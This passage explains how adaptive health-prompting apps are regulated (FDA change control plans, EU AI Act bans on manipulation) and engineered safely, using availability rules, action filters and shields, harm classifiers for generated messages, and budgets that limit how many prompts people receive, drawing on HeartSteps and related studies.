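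A US device maker normally needs a new FDA submission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That would be unworkable for an app that updates weekly. Since late 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has offered an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes planned changes, the FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and changes that follow the plan need no further submission.

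The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). A plan describes the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. When the FDA first finalised the guidance in December 2024, National Law Review explained that it covers changes that software makes to itself as well as changes that people make. Healthcare Dive adds that makers should specify whether a change will be the same for everyone or differ between patients. Updates to the shared Oralytics policy would be the same for everyone, while updates to the separate HeartSteps learners would differ.

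In *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the December 2024 version of the guidance, FDA officials suggested setting limits on automatic updates. In their example, the maker of software that highlights possible cancers could retrain it to work faster, as long as its accuracy stayed above levels set in the plan.

A prompting app could have a similar plan. The plan might allow weekly retraining to change the probability of a prompt in each state, but limit each person to three prompts a day. The FDA wouldn't set that limit, but once it authorised the plan, an update that broke the limit would fall outside the plan and probably need a new submission. The maker also has to test each change against criteria fixed in advance. If all 91 HeartSteps users had been enrolled at once, nightly updates would have meant 91 changes a night, so software would have to do the testing.

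These plans are optional and were rare at first. According to Carvalho (2025), the FDA had authorised 1,016 devices that used AI or machine learning by the end of 2024, and 15 of them had a plan. Similarly, under Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, if a high-risk system keeps learning after release, changes that its provider specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications and don't require a new assessment.

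### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Two of its bans matter most for a system that tries to change behaviour. Both have applied since 2 February 2025.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act covers AI that uses subliminal methods or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The techniques must have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person" or group, as quoted in Inside Privacy. The distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. It must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

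Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the AI materially distorts a person's behavior and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Grief and loneliness aren't on the list, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 5(1)(a), which bans manipulative techniques, can cover people whose vulnerability has another cause.

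The Act also imposes duties for high-risk systems, such as managing risks and providing human oversight, but these don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

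An app that is a medical device is high-risk only if medical device law requires a notified body to assess it. These duties therefore don't apply to a fitness app that isn't a medical device, or to a class I app that its maker certifies alone. They also don't apply to an app released before August 2028, unless its design changes significantly after that date. If the app keeps learning in ways the provider planned in advance, that probably wouldn't count as such a change.

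Medical devices may lose most of these duties. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports a December 2025 proposal to move devices to the part of the Act's product list where sector law mainly governs. The Omnibus moved only machinery, so the 2028 date still applies to devices unless the December proposal becomes law.

### A step-count app that learns to use guilt

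A step-count app's message library might include "You've let yourself down again today." If this message adds more steps than the friendly ones, the algorithm will learn to send it more often, even though nobody at the company decided to make people feel guilty.

| Rules | Effect on the guilt messages | Burden and number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| US research ethics | A board can remove them before the trial | Consent must cover foreseeable discomfort; no set number |
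| FDA wellness policy | None, if the app makes only fitness claims | None |
| FDA device rules | The maker must show that the device is safe and effective; a plan can let the mix of messages change | No set number, but a limit in the plan binds the maker |
| EU device rules | The maker must assess and reduce risks, if it claims a medical purpose | No set number |
| AI Act bans | Illegal if they materially distort behaviour and make significant harm likely | Repetition can add to the harm; no set number |
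| AI Act high-risk duties | From August 2028, the provider of a device that needs outside assessment must manage risks to health | No set number |

The bans are the hardest to apply. The company can't rely on its lack of intent, because the bans also cover effects it didn't intend. The Future of Privacy Forum, summarising the European Commission's guidelines, reports an exception when manipulation is incidental and the provider took appropriate preventive measures. A company that rewarded its algorithm only for steps and never checked which messages it favoured would struggle to qualify.

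However, the guidelines' ban does not cover emotional appeals that are transparent and accurate. "You missed your goal today" may be blunt but true, while "Your family is disappointed in you" is deceptive if the app doesn't know what the family thinks.

The first ban also requires significant harm. For most people, the messages lead to a bad mood and a short walk, which is unlikely to be enough. For someone with an eating disorder who exercises compulsively, weeks of such messages could contribute to serious injury. Under the guidelines, vulnerability and cumulative effects count when assessing harm, so the same message could be legal for most users and illegal for a few. If the disorder counts as a disability, the second ban might apply too, though it is unclear whether an algorithm "exploits" a condition that it has no record of. Recital 29 exempts lawful medical treatment, such as psychological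 therapy, when it follows medical standards, but an ordinary fitness app couldn't claim this exemption.

In the United States, a fitness app that makes no medical claims would be subject mainly to consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which could include the false claim about the family. It would have a harder case against a guilt-inducing message that was true.

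The designer cannot determine from these rules whether three prompts a day is too many, and most of the rules allow the guilt messages in at least some circumstances. The company can still choose to remove those messages from the library, and it would then not have to identify the few users for whom they would be illegal.

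## Ruling out unsafe moments and messages

A hard constraint is a limit that holds at every decision, regardless of how much reward the system gives up. Removing the guilt messages from the step-count app's library would be one, because the algorithm could no longer send them even if they would add steps. Hard constraints can restrict both when an app sends a prompt and what the prompt contains.

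### Availability

A person is available at a decision time if sending a prompt is permissible and feasible. HeartSteps checked availability before the learning algorithm made any choice. If the person was available, the algorithm computed the probability of sending an activity suggestion, and the app used that probability to decide at random whether to send one. If the person was unavailable, the app sent nothing.

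Meng and colleagues list four rules for the HeartSteps messages that interrupted sitting. A person was unavailable if any of these was true:

- they had taken more than 2,000 steps in the previous 120 minutes;
- the server had no data from their watch for the previous 40 minutes;
- they had received a notification of any type in the previous hour;
- they had set the app to "do not disturb".

These rules and the requirement that the person had been sitting excluded 87.7% of the 1.36 million decision times that Meng and colleagues analysed, so the app made a random choice at only about one in eight.

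For the activity suggestions, Liao and colleagues add a rule that the app should send nothing if sensors indicate that the person might be driving. The list for the sitting messages doesn't include driving, although a step counter can't distinguish an hour in the car from an hour on the sofa. Ghosh and colleagues write that HeartSteps didn't allow notifications while the user was driving, so a separate check may have covered both kinds of message. Any app with several sources of prompts needs to apply the same driving check to all of them.

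The rule about missing data withholds messages when data are missing, which can go on for a long time. From 15 February to 9 April 2020, a server fault kept the watches' step counts from reaching HeartSteps. If the rule worked as described, nobody got a sitting message for nearly eight weeks. Withholding messages is a safe way to fail, but somebody has to notice the failure.

### From a proposed action to a prompt

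Availability rules settle whether the algorithm may choose. An action filter checks what it has chosen, which matters when an app has many messages and only some of them suit a particular person. Suppose that a fitness app is about to act at six in the evening:

1. The policy proposes an action, such as a message about losing weight.
2. The filter checks the moment. It looks for signs of driving, a recent notification or a "do not disturb" setting.
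3. The filter compares the message's labels with the person's exclusions, such as no weight messages for someone with an eating disorder.
4. If every check passes, the app sends the message. If a check fails or lacks the data it needs, the app takes a default action instead, usually sending nothing.
5. The app records the proposal, the result of each check and what it finally did.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three ways to enforce such rules. Masking removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses, replacement swaps a forbidden choice for a permitted one, and projection changes a forbidden choice to the nearest permitted action. Projection works for a motor, where a filter can reduce the force slightly, but there's no obvious way to tell which permitted message is nearest to a forbidden one.

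Masking and replacement can lead to different numbers of prompts. Suppose the policy gives silence a probability of 0.5, a walking message 0.3 and a weight message 0.2, but this person mustn't receive weight messages. If the filter replaces the weight message with silence, the chance of a prompt falls to 0.3. If it masks the weight message and rescales the rest, the chance is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. Replacing with silence is more cautious where burden is a concern. Krasowski and colleagues found that replacement performed best on average, but they tested it on balancing a pendulum and steadying a quadrotor, so their result is weak evidence about messages.

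Sending nothing isn't always a safe default. If the filter blocks a walking suggestion because the person has just written about harming themselves, the app should also alert a member of staff.

In *Learning to Intervene*, Aboze and Owobowale (2026) propose putting this kind of filter at the centre of a health app. A learned policy suggests actions, and auditable rules reject the unsafe ones. They want every delivered action to be traceable to the component responsible, and they set out limits on what such rules can guarantee. Their preprint, posted in July 2026 before peer review, is explicitly a framework and reports no trial, so it adds no evidence that filters protect people.

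### What a formal guarantee needs

An action filter is also called a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to learning systems from earlier work on enforcing rules while a system runs. In this version, a program computes the list of forbidden actions from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment, so engineers don't have to write the list by hand. The rule is written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time. For example, G(driving → no prompt) would mean that at every step (G), if the person is driving, the system sends no prompt.

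The worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. While its valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second, and up to 1 litre flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The program treats this as a game in which the tank can behave in any way the model allows. It permits an action only if the controller can still meet these requirements afterwards, whatever the tank does.

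The resulting shield doesn't let the controller open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres while nothing flowed out. A check based only on the present level might allow the valve to open at 98 litres, when it would be too late to prevent an overflow.

A prompting app can plan ahead in the same way when the rule concerns its own actions. Suppose a person needs a medicine reminder at six o'clock and the app must leave an hour between notifications. A filter that checks only the past hour would allow a walking suggestion at half past five, then block the medicine reminder. A shield would block the walking suggestion instead. The shield needs no model of the person, because the app controls both notifications.

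Preventing harm to the person is much harder. To guarantee that nobody deletes the app in irritation, a designer would need a firm upper limit on how much each prompt can increase irritation, like the maximum inflow in the tank example. People vary too much for that. A model cautious enough to cover everyone would include someone who deletes the app after one unwelcome prompt, so a shield computed from it would block every prompt. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that methods with hard guarantees don't apply where no adequate safety model exists. In health apps, the practical alternative is hand-written rules about the app's own actions and the facts it can measure.

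### Recording what the app actually did

A filter can distort what the system learns if the records don't show when it overrode the policy. Suppose the policy proposes a suggestion at 100 decision times and silence at another 100, and the person is driving at 20 of each. They take no steps while driving. At the other decision times, they average 300 steps after a suggestion and 250 without one, so the true benefit is 50 steps.

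| How the learner reads the records | Steps with a suggestion | Steps without | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| By proposed action, including blocked suggestions | 240 | 200 | 40 |
| By actual action, at all 200 moments | 300 | 167 | 133 |
| By actual action, at the 160 available moments | 300 | 250 | 50 |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises that a shielded system learn from both the action it proposed and the one it executed. In the example, this isn't enough by itself, because if the learner treats time spent driving as ordinary time without a suggestion, suggestions look more than twice as effective as they are, and the app will send too many. HeartSteps avoided this error by estimating the benefit of suggestions only from available moments.

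The app also has to record the probability it actually used. If the policy computes a probability of 0.95 and a cap lowers it to 0.8, the app should record 0.8. At a blocked moment, the probability of sending is zero. The HeartSteps algorithm used the recorded probabilities to keep its estimate of a suggestion's effect accurate even when its model of ordinary walking was wrong. Researchers also need them to analyse the trial.

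Designers must also choose how to score an action that the filter rejects. Alshiekh and colleagues describe penalizing it, so that the policy learns to stop proposing it, or giving it the reward earned by the replacement action. Neither option makes it safe to remove the filter once learning ends. In a prompting app, a penalty could also mislead the learning algorithm. If the policy's state doesn't include whether the person is driving, penalizing every suggestion blocked on the drive home would make early-evening suggestions look bad even on days when the person takes the train.

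Meng and colleagues report that the HeartSteps system stored a single yes-or-no record of availability for the sitting messages, so analysts couldn't tell which of the four rules had applied. A person might have been unavailable because the watch had lost its connection or because the algorithm had sent a message half an hour earlier, and only the second reason depends on the algorithm. Analysts also couldn't see how often people chose "do not disturb", although an increase in its use could be an early sign that prompts were becoming a burden. The system could have stored a separate value for each rule with almost no extra effort.

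### When the sensors are wrong

As in the earlier driving example, a detector that misses some drives lets some prompts through. In a learning system, the number also depends on the probability of sending. Suppose an app has five decision times a day for 90 days and a person is driving at 5% of them. If the detector misses 10% of driving and the app sends a prompt with probability 0.5 whenever it thinks the person is available, the expected number of prompts while driving is

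5 × 90 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 1.125,

or about 1.1 per person. With no detector, it would be about 11. All of these inputs are assumptions, and some people would do worse. The five times in HeartSteps roughly matched the morning commute, midday, mid-afternoon, the evening commute and after dinner. Someone who was driving at one of those times every day would get about 4.5 prompts at the wheel with the same detector.

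The average can also mislead if the detector's errors are not spread evenly across people. If misses are independent, about two people in three get at least one prompt while driving. But a detector that relies on a Bluetooth link to the car would fail on every trip in a car without Bluetooth. If one person in ten drives such a car and the detector works perfectly for everyone else, the average is still 1.1 prompts per person, but that one person gets all 11. A team should therefore test its detector on different cars and phones and report the results for each.

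It could also make the detector more cautious. Suppose the original detector wrongly reports driving at 10% of moments when the person isn't driving, and a more sensitive setting cuts missed drives to 2% but raises these false alarms to 30%. Prompts while driving would fall from 1.1 to about 0.2 per person, but the app would block about 64 of roughly 214 harmless prompts over the 90 days, up from 21. That is a reasonable tradeoff for walking suggestions, since missing one does little harm. For a medicine reminder, the app could instead hold the message until the drive seems to be over.

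To adjust the detector this way, the app needs the estimated probability that the person is driving, not just a "driving" or "not driving" label. Karine, Klasnja and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Context Inference Error and Partial Observability*, simulated a similar problem with stress. Their simulated sensor was wrong 10% to 41% of the time about whether a person was stressed. A message tailored to the wrong state produced no extra steps and raised the risk that the person would quit, and three such messages in a row were enough to end the simulation. Policies that used the probability of stress could significantly outperform policies that used only the more likely state.

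The simulation did not include driving, and its results depend on invented rules for how people react. But the principle is easy to apply to a filter. A designer can block prompts whenever the estimated chance that someone is driving is above, say, 5%, instead of waiting until driving is the most likely explanation.

### Settings that people control

The "do not disturb" setting in HeartSteps covers situations that no sensor would detect, such as a funeral or a sleeping baby. It is a hard constraint because the algorithm can't override it, even when the expected reward is high. If the person's preference were only an input to the algorithm, the algorithm could still send a prompt.

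The phone should check these settings and the driving rule when it delivers each prompt. Otherwise, if the app schedules prompts in advance, as Oralytics did, someone who pauses it at noon could still get the evening reminder. The pause should also apply to every part of the app that sends prompts.

People may want to rule out certain messages as well as times of day. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Karine and Marlin in which a Thompson sampling bandit suggests a message and a language model checks it against preferences the person has stated. For example, if someone writes that they've hurt an ankle, the model could reject a suggestion to go for a walk. Written preferences cover cases that a settings menu would omit, but a language model can misread them, so this check is a sensible addition to fixed rules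 but should not replace a pause button.

Settings also affect what the system learns. People are more likely to pause prompts when they're busy or annoyed, so the system collects its data when prompts are most welcome. Estimates from that data don't show how prompts would work during the pauses. If people mute the app in the phone's own settings, the server may keep recording unnoticed prompts as sent, and the learner will underestimate the effect of prompts.

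### Messages from a fixed library

When an app sends messages only from a fixed library, experts can read them all in advance. StayWell, a 60-day texting programme for managing stress and mood, used a fixed library. *Personalizing digital mental health* reports that StayWell's final library had 192 messages in six categories. Before the last phase, the team edited, reclassified or deleted older messages and removed references to social distancing. The learning system described in *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* could choose a message category (or no message) and one of three time windows, but it couldn't write new messages.

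The library doesn't cover people's replies. StayWell scanned replies in English and Spanish for words such as "suicide", "bridge" and "gun", then emailed the research team, who reviewed each alert within 24 hours. A keyword list will flag a message about walking over a bridge and miss someone who writes "I can't do this any more". A day is also a long time to wait for someone in danger, so an app like this should tell people clearly that nobody reads replies as they arrive and where to get urgent help.

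Language models can help draft a library without weakening this control, as they did for PEARL. In the protocol *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence*, researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to draft reminders, edited them and asked 100 people to rate them. They kept a reminder only if it scored above 5 out of 7 for its intended theme and below 4 for the other theme. This tested whether people recognised that a message was about losing a reward, but not whether the message would upset anybody.

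The same method could test for harm if raters answered questions about guilt or pressure. The raters would have to include people at particular risk, because a general sample of 100 would contain very few of them, as would a small trial.

### Messages written for each person

Some newer systems have a language model write each message just before it is sent, because people tire of repeated messages and a fixed library can't refer to the details of someone's day. In *The Last JITAI?* (Haag, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 decided whether to prompt three invented heart patients in a range of situations and wrote the messages. Raters scored its responses at 5.46 out of 7 for appropriateness, and those of health professionals at 4.59. No patient received the messages, and the GPT-4 version used dates from June 2023.

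Song and colleagues tested five ways of producing messages about exercise, randomly assigning each participant to one of them each day for 28 days. One method combined a bandit with a language model. The bandit chose one of four message types, such as the benefits of exercise or the downsides of inactivity, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote a message of that type. Its prompt included the person's confidence about exercising and a few sentences they had written about their day.

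The 54 active participants rated 941 messages from 1 to 5. Messages from the combined system averaged 3.79, and fixed messages chosen by a bandit averaged 2.76. The generated messages were also longer, which may explain part of the difference. A version in which the language model both chose the message type and wrote the message also averaged 3.79, so there's no sign that the bandit made the messages more acceptable. The bandit does have a safety advantage, because engineers can inspect and restrict how it chooses the type. For example, they could remove messages about the downsides of inactivity, which got the lowest ratings of the four types.

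The study's published algorithm shows no check between generating a message and delivering it, although such outlines often leave out details. The team recorded mood and stress every day but didn't use them to choose or write messages, so a very low mood score wouldn't have blocked a message about the harms of inactivity. The sample instructions for the language model also give a range of −6 to +6, apparently in error, for a motivation score that the study defines as −3 to +3. If the live system used those instructions, the model would have treated the strongest possible answer as moderate. A reviewer who saw only the finished message would probably miss the error.

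High ratings don't establish that messages are safe, especially since 39 of the 93 enrolled participants weren't active, and people who stop responding give no ratings. *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, which had clinicians rate generated replies for online therapy, makes the same point about its own results. Scores for professionalism can't replace a systematic check for dangers such as false reassurance or a poor response to suicidal thoughts. The evidence on benefits is also uneven. The review *Large language models for promoting physical activity* reports that it ranges from a controlled trial that measured behaviour to ratings of messages that no user received. Field comparisons of the two approaches have begun to appear, including *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026).

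*Bloom* (2025) describes a more thorough check for a health coach based on a language model. The designers listed categories of harm, including unsafe exercise advice and messages that trigger concerns about body image. For each category, a language model given a few labelled examples classifies every draft message as harmful or harmless and gives a reason. If any classifier flags the draft, another step rewrites it before the person sees it. The team tested the filters on 400 examples of its own and 100 from ten outside researchers.

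A test of that size can't support a claim of zero harm. Even if a filter caught all of 100 harmful messages, its true miss rate could be as high as 3%. Suppose an app sends 1,000 people one message a day for 90 days, and 1% of the drafts, or 900, are harmful. A 3% miss rate would let 27 of them through. *Bloom* also measures the success of rewriting by how many messages the system still classifies as harmful afterwards, so a harmful message that the classifier can't recognise counts as a success.

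When a classifier flags a draft, an app can get closer to a hard constraint by sending an approved library message instead of rewriting the draft, since a rewrite could be harmful too. The app also needs to record the exact words it sends. *Generator-Mediated Bandits* (2025) separates the action an algorithm chooses from the text a generator then produces, because the same instruction can yield different messages. If someone complains about a message and the app recorded only its type, the team won't know what that person read.

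Having a person approve every message would be a stronger safeguard, but reviewing 1,000 messages a day at 15 seconds each would take more than four hours. For most apps, it makes more sense to generate messages in advance, have experts review them, and let the algorithm choose among the approved ones. The messages will be less personal, but the team can check each one against its rules before anyone receives it.

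## Limiting how many prompts a person receives

A filter that judges prompts one at a time would let an app send someone twenty in a day, as long as each was suitably worded and came at a harmless moment. Preventing this requires a limit on the total number of prompts, often called a budget.

### A maximum, an average and an even spread

An app can enforce a strict maximum, such as three prompts in any 24 hours, just by counting the prompts it has sent, so the limit holds however badly the app predicts what the person will do next.

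A target for the average number of prompts per day allows more prompts on some days than on others. Designers meet the target by choosing the probability of sending a prompt at each decision time, because these probabilities add up to the expected number of prompts. For example, ten decision times with a probability of 0.15 each give an expected 1.5 prompts.

Some designers also want prompts spread evenly over the moments when one could help. *Just-in-Time but Not Too Much* (Liao, Dempsey and colleagues, 2018) points out that there may be many more such moments than prompts a person should receive. An app that sent a prompt at every opportunity might reach its limit by mid-morning. Spreading prompts evenly also helps researchers. If people are often stressed while sitting but receive few prompts at those times, the team can't learn whether prompts help a stressed person.

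### Why the number of opportunities matters

As Meng and colleagues explain, the HeartSteps messages that interrupted sitting had both an average target and an even-spread target. The team divided each twelve-hour day into three blocks of four hours, with 48 decision times per block, and aimed for 0.5 messages per block, or 1.5 a day. Only some decision times counted. A *risk time* was one at which the person was both sedentary and available. (The term also covers moments when someone trying to quit smoking might relapse.)

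If a block were certain to contain 20 risk times, the app could send a message at each with probability 0.5/20 = 0.025. The probabilities would be equal and add up to 0.5, so the app would meet both targets. But if the person sat for longer than expected and 40 risk times occurred, the expected number of messages would be 1, double the target. If only 10 occurred, it would be 0.25. The true number is available only when the block ends, which is too late to choose the right probability.

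### Sequential Risk Time Sampling, step by step

The method that HeartSteps used, Sequential Risk Time Sampling (SeqRTS), replaces the unknown number with a forecast and revises the probability as the block goes on. At each decision time, the app does the following:

1. If the person is active or unavailable, it sends nothing and spends none of the budget.
2. At a risk time, it forecasts how many more risk times will follow in the block.
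3. It adds up the probabilities it has already used in the block and subtracts them from the budget.
4. It divides what is left by the forecast plus one, to include the present moment.
5. It keeps the result between 0.005 and 0.2, then uses that probability to decide at random whether to send a message.

Before step 5 adjusts it, the probability at time t is

p_t = (N − Σ p_s) / (1 + g_t),

where N is the budget for the block, Σ p_s is the sum of the probabilities at earlier risk times, and g_t is the forecast.

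With a perfect forecast, the formula gives every risk time the same probability, which is the ideal. If 20 risk times are coming, the first probability is 0.5/(1 + 19) = 0.025. That leaves 0.475 for the other 19, or 0.025 each.

Suppose instead that the app forecasts 20 risk times, but after the tenth it revises its forecast because the person will probably be sedentary for 30 more. It has used 0.25 and has 0.25 left, so the probability falls to 0.25/30, or about 0.008. This correction keeps the expected total at 0.5, but the messages are no longer evenly spread, because one was three times as likely at each of the first ten risk times as at each later one.

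To forecast sedentary time, the HeartSteps app estimated how much longer the current spell of sitting would last, then assumed that the person would be sedentary for about half of the time left after it. The app used only the hour of the day and the length of the current spell, and it interpreted them using patterns from the first HeartSteps trial. The forecast changed during a block, but the team never updated the underlying model during the later trials or fitted it to individuals.

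These forecasts were generally too high. One likely reason is that the model predicted sitting but did not account for whether the person would be available. The team compensated by raising the budget in the formula from 0.5 to 1.8, a value it chose by simulating the method on data from the first trial. At the start of a block, the model would predict roughly 24 risk times, but real blocks averaged about eight. With a budget of 0.5, eight risk times, each with a 0.5/25 chance of a message, would give an expected 0.16 messages. With a budget of 1.8, they would give about 0.58, which is much closer to the target.

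The drawback is that the method then relies on forecasts being wrong by a similar amount for everyone. If all 25 risk times in this example occurred, the probabilities would add up to 1.8 over four hours. The one-hour gap between notifications would reduce the number of messages somewhat, but the person would still probably get far more than the team intended.

SeqRTS also doesn't count the messages it sends. The budget falls by the probability used, whether or not the app sends a message, so someone who gets two messages early in a block is no less likely to get a third once the hour's gap has passed. That gap is the only strict limit on the daily total that Meng and colleagues describe, and it would allow 12 messages in a twelve-hour day. The 0.2 ceiling on the probability adds little protection. Meng and colleagues calculate that sending with probability 0.2 whenever someone was sedentary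 would produce about 15 messages a day, ignoring availability. They chose the ceiling mainly so that people with few sedentary moments would still get enough messages.

### How it performed in HeartSteps

Meng and colleagues evaluated the method with data from 82 participants in the second and third versions of HeartSteps. The app sent messages at 10,137 of 166,742 risk times, or about 6%.

Those participants contributed 9,423 days, excluding the eight-week server fault. The app sent them an average of 1.08 messages a day, well below the target of 1.5. But it couldn't send a sitting message on about a third of those days because the person was never available. Usually they weren't wearing the watch, it wasn't connected, or they were active all day. Meng and colleagues therefore counted only the 6,327 days with at least one available decision time. They also dropped the 5.4% of blocks in which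 a coding error had affected at least half of the decision times.

On that basis, they estimate an average of 1.49 messages a day (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 1.62). Dividing all 10,137 messages by 6,327 days gives 1.60. Meng and colleagues don't reconcile the two figures, but dropping the faulty blocks and any messages in them may explain some of the gap.

The 1.49 average measures how the algorithm performed when it could act, while the 1.08 average is closer to what people experienced over their whole time in the study. If someone took the watch off because the messages annoyed them, neither average would show a failure to limit burden, because those days would be excluded from the first and would lower the second.

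The average number of messages a day depends a lot on which days are counted. In an earlier conference talk, *An Algorithm to Determine Treatment Timing in Mobile Health*, Meng (2021) counted days on which the server had recorded at least one step, and found an average of 1.41 messages a day across 81 users. The standard deviation between users was 0.60, so many users' averages differed from the overall average by half a message or more.

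In the 2025 evaluation, people who had taken at least 7,500 steps a day before the messages began received an average of 1.1 messages. Less active people who sat for eight hours or more a day received 2.0, a third above the target, and everyone else received about 1.4. This pattern follows from the inflated budget, because the app has more chances to send messages to people who sit more. Meng and colleagues suggest tuning the method separately for these groups, then adjusting it during the study according to how sedentary each person has been over the past five days.

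Even a person with the right average would get many prompts on some days. If prompts arrived independently, someone averaging 1.5 a day would get four or more on about one day in 15, and someone averaging 2.0 would do so on one day in seven. A strict maximum of three a day would lower these averages only to about 1.41 and 1.78. A counter enforcing that maximum would therefore have removed very few prompts for most people and the most for those whom the algorithm prompted too often.

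The probability of sending a message was fairly even within each block. Meng and colleagues found that the probabilities typically differed from their block's average by about 0.01 in the first two blocks and 0.017 in the third, a result they consider good. The app sent a message at about 6% of risk times, so 0.01 is roughly a sixth of a typical probability.

The third block was worse because a coding error in converting time zones left the forecast undefined, mostly in the evening. The software then used the minimum probability of 0.005, so people got too few messages about sitting. This was fortunate, because using the maximum of 0.2 could have produced a burst of messages every evening.

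### Budgets that hold when the forecast is wrong

SeqRTS met its average through tuning, and the same settings could have sent too many messages with different participants. In *Online Uniform Sampling*, Liu, Gan and colleagues (2024) looked for a method that keeps the expected number of messages within the budget however many risk times occur. They assume that an adversary picks the number of risk times, anywhere from the budget to the number of decision times.

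Their algorithm starts with a random guess at the number of risk times, between the budget and e (about 2.718) times the budget. It keeps the probability of sending a prompt constant until the person has had more risk times than the guess. It then multiplies the guess by e, lowers the probability and repeats the process.

Suppose the budget is 1.5 messages, the day has 144 decision times and the first guess is 3. The app sends a message with probability 0.18 at each of the first three risk times, about 0.07 at each of the next five and 0.016 at each of the fourteen after that. Averaged over the random guesses, the probabilities add up to at most 1.5, even if the person sits all day. Because this limits only the average, a person can still get three or four messages on a particular day. But the limit holds for each person, including the very sedentary people who got too many messages in HeartSteps.

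Liu and colleagues also prove how well the algorithm does compared with a planner that knew the number of risk times in advance. They score each method by the expected number of messages minus a penalty for unevenness. The competitive ratio is the share of the planner's score that the algorithm is guaranteed to achieve in the worst case. In a second version, the app also has a forecast range, such as 10 to 30 risk times, and the proof assumes the true number falls within it. The table gives the guarantees for a budget of 1.5.

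| Most risk times possible (or top of the forecast range) | Without a forecast | With a forecast range |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 5 to 11 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 12 or more | 0.23 | 0.26 |

If the range narrows to a single correct number, the second version matches the planner exactly. The budget holds in every row, so the low ratios mean that, in the worst case, people get too few messages or get them unevenly. When no forecast is available, Liu and colleagues recommend a design that avoids the bottom row. In a twelve-hour day with this budget, the app would check for sitting about once every 65 minutes instead of every five.

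When Liu and colleagues applied the methods to data from the first HeartSteps trial, the version with a forecast range scored higher than SeqRTS, which sometimes used up its budget early even with a fairly accurate forecast. The comparison somewhat disadvantages SeqRTS because the penalty grows as the lowest probability shrinks, and they scored SeqRTS as if it sent messages with a probability of one in a million once its budget had run out. The system that people used had a minimum probability of 0.005.

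### Saving a prompt for the moment of greatest need

In Liu and colleagues' algorithm, the probability of a message can only fall as the day goes on. This works well when all risk times are equally important, but it would work poorly for someone who most needs help at nine in the evening.

A strict maximum can cause the same problem. Suppose an app may send three prompts a day, and a person has ten ordinary opportunities before a craving in the evening. If the app sends a prompt at each opportunity with probability 0.5 until it reaches the maximum, it will have one left for the craving on 5% of days. Lowering the probability to 0.2 raises that to 68%.

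Reserving one of the three prompts for high-need moments would keep it available every day, as long as the app could recognise those moments. But if a craving detector gave a false alarm at 5% of the ordinary opportunities, the reserved prompt would be used up before the evening on 40% of days. On days without a craving, the person would get one fewer prompt, which is a small loss if the ordinary prompts do little good.

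*The Stratified Micro-Randomized Trial Design* (Dempsey, Liao and colleagues, 2017) describes a smoking study with separate reminder budgets for stressed and non-stressed periods. For ten days, participants wore sensors for ten hours a day, and software classified each minute as stressed or not. The app reminded participants to do a stress-reduction exercise, aiming for an average of 1.5 reminders a day while they were stressed and 1.5 while they weren't.

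Suppose someone is stressed for 60 of the 600 minutes. If the app spread a single budget of three reminders over the whole day, an average of 0.3 would arrive during stress. A separate budget for stressed moments raises that to 1.5. Dempsey and colleagues divided the budget mainly to collect enough data on stressed moments, but the same design can reserve prompts for people in difficulty. It doesn't always work, because a reminder at a calm moment made the person unavailable for the next hour, even if stress began ten minutes later.

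Another option is to limit prompts only during calmer moments. *Proximal Effects of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation* reports a trial that split the day into six two-hour blocks. In each block, the app could randomly decide whether to send support at most once while the person had little negative emotion and at most once while they weren't smoking. The team set these limits to reduce the burden on participants.

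An app can use a forecast to decide whether a prompt would help more now or later. For example, it might have one prompt left, which would add 50 steps if sent now. At the last opportunity of the day, there is a 30% chance that a prompt would add 200 steps, and otherwise it would add 40. Waiting would add an average of 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 40 = 88 steps, so the app should wait. If the chance of adding 200 steps were only 5%, waiting would add an average of 48, and the app should send the prompt now.

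A learning system also has to discover these values while it spends the budget. Researchers call this problem a bandit with knapsacks. The standard version assumes that each action's rewards and costs follow the same odds every time, and that the process stops when the budget runs out. Algorithms for this version never exceed the budget, and they earn close to the best possible reward if the budget is large. Three prompts a day is a very small budget, and the odds change if repeated prompts make people respond less.

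### When people respond again after a rest

A fixed budget counts every prompt equally, but a prompt after a quiet week may work better than a seventh prompt in seven days. Some bandit models account for this. In one family, each type of message becomes less effective as the app uses it and recovers while the app uses something else.

Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, model the person instead of the message. They give each patient an engagement level x, which represents the capacity to follow recommendations. For a single type of prompt, it changes from one day to the next according to

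x_{t+1} = a·x_t + b·u_t + c·d_t + noise.

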